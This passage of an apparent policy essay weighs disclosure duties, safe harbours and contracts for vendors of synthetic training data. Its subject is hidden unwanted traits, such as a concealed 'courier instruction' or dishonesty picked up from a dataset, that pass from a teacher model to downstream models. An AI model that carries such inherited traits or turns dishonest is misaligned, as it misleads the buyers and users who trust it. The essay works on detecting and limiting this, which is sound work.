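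A shared base should therefore require additional tests, but the ordinary tests should apply even when the bases differ. B can tell V which base it uses, but A may be willing to reveal its own only to a confidential auditor. The rule would burden open research most, because researchers often use an open model to generate data for another copy of the same model. Limiting the rule to paid sales would exempt most of them.

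### Warning earlier buyers

Developers can discover a dataset's side effects after they have released a model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made after deployment, that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. If a vendor had sold the same dataset to ten companies and one had found the fault, the other nine would not have known about it unless someone told them.

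Senator Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* offers a partial model. It gives a developer that discovers a new and material failure 30 days to update its public documentation. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity for any harm the delay causes. The bill is about AI products, so applying the deadline to a data vendor and requiring it to notify buyers directly is an inference.

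The duty would not have prevented the first burn from a wrong pressure-cooker valve, but it could prevent later ones. Suppose ten buyers each have a 20% chance of finding the trait within a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one finds it is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If buyers must report such findings to V, and V must pass them on to its other buyers, each buyer's chance of hearing about the trait rises from 20% to about 89%. A small vendor would need to send only a few emails, and for a free dataset a notice on the download page may be enough.

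A serious drawback of the reporting duty is that it gives vendors a reason not to look for problems, and buyers may prefer to repair their models quietly. Also making tests compulsory would reduce the vendors' incentive not to look. Getting buyers to report is harder, but vendors could offer them anonymity, since other customers need to know about the trait but not who found it. To avoid false alarms, whoever issues a warning should state whether anyone has reproduced the result against a control.

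### Protection for vendors that disclose and test

Lawmakers have proposed several safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act would shield developers from liability for errors their products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them for a client. Developers would have to publish their training-data sources and the system prompt, but could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if they gave written reasons. The Act would not protect developers who acted recklessly.

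The nonprofit Fathom wants states to set up voluntary testing panels. In return, companies that prove they follow safety standards would get some legal immunity, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom backs California's SB 813, which would let private organisations certify developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would give a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the developer caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

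None of these bills is about data vendors. A version adapted for them could protect V against claims over an undiscovered trait if V had named its teacher model, given the buyer its prompts, tested the full file and passed on later warnings. This protection would encourage V to disclose facts that it now has reason to hide.

Critics worry that safe harbours require too little in return. OpenAI supports Illinois' SB 3444, which would shield AI developers from liability in cases as serious as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics consider the bill unusually permissive. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) summary, a developer could meet the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. A vendor should have to produce test results,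 because a promise to follow a standard would not reveal either fault in V's dialogues.

IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require audits of large developers twice a year and shield the auditors from liability. If V chose and paid a tester with the same protection, the tester would have little reason to test thoroughly.

The protection may also be worth too little to V to justify testing, because V has only $200,000 to lose. At a 2% chance of a harmful trait, complete immunity would save it at most $4,000 in expected payments, less than the $30,000 cost of the tests. A vendor with $4 million at stake would save up to $80,000, so it might well run them. A safe harbour would therefore mostly attract larger vendors, unless buyers refused untested data. It should cover only claims by other businesses, so that the burned customer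 keeps whatever claim she has against V.

### Documentation duties for distilled models

New York briefly had a law that covered the most expensive frontier models and some models distilled from them. This was the original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. According to Alston & Bird, a distilled model counted only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing. B's fine-tuning would have fallen far below that threshold.

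Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that removed distilled models from the definition, before the law's effective date of 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the changes aligned the act with California's law, so the removal is weak evidence that lawmakers thought the rule unworkable. The original rule addressed catastrophic risks from very capable models, but an inexpensive distilled model can inherit unwanted behavior without much capability.

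A duty to document hidden traits would look more like the standard model card that Chae and colleagues propose. The card names a model's teachers, and hubs would carry it forward to later models. If the duty applied whenever a developer deliberately trained on an identified model's outputs, B would have to name A's model and C would have to pass the name on. Developers who accidentally collected generated text from web pages would be exempt. This distinction between deliberate and accidental use is an inference, and a regulator would need B's purchase records to enforce it.

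Open-source developers have reason to worry if a statute calls B's model a "derivative" of A's, because A may then argue that its licence should apply to B's model. Maldonado warns that political pressure can extend such laws beyond their original targets, and wants explicit protection for open-source development. Lawmakers could address both concerns by stating that the duty gives A no rights in B's model, and by requiring each developer to record only its immediate sources and link to those sources' records.

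### Leaving the matter to contract

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, opposes new rules. Asked about Chinese distillation, he replied "I would do nothing" and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He was discussing copying between competitors, so his argument does not settle whether a vendor should have to disclose a prompt. However, a rule that makes distillation slower or more expensive would hurt the startups he has in mind.

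Maldonado wants lawmakers to regulate harmful conduct but not the technique itself. Woodman and Sundararajan (2025), in *As AI blurs the lines between real and synthetic data*, urge business leaders to build their own systems for tracing data.

Contracts do have advantages. Researchers still disagree about when subliminal transfer happens, so a statute might require the wrong tests for years, while V and B can change theirs next month. If B insists on seeing the prompt, it can find the courier instruction before paying. Large buyers could make such terms standard without legislation, and this would put no new burden on open research.

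However, C downloaded B's model free under a standard licence, so it cannot demand the prompt from anyone. The other nine buyers have no contract with B, so B has no duty to tell them what it found. A supporter of relying on contracts could answer that C should choose models with better records, and liability to its own customers gives C a reason to do so. That works only if enough developers publish those records to give C a choice, and developers on Hugging Face have so far done this poorly.
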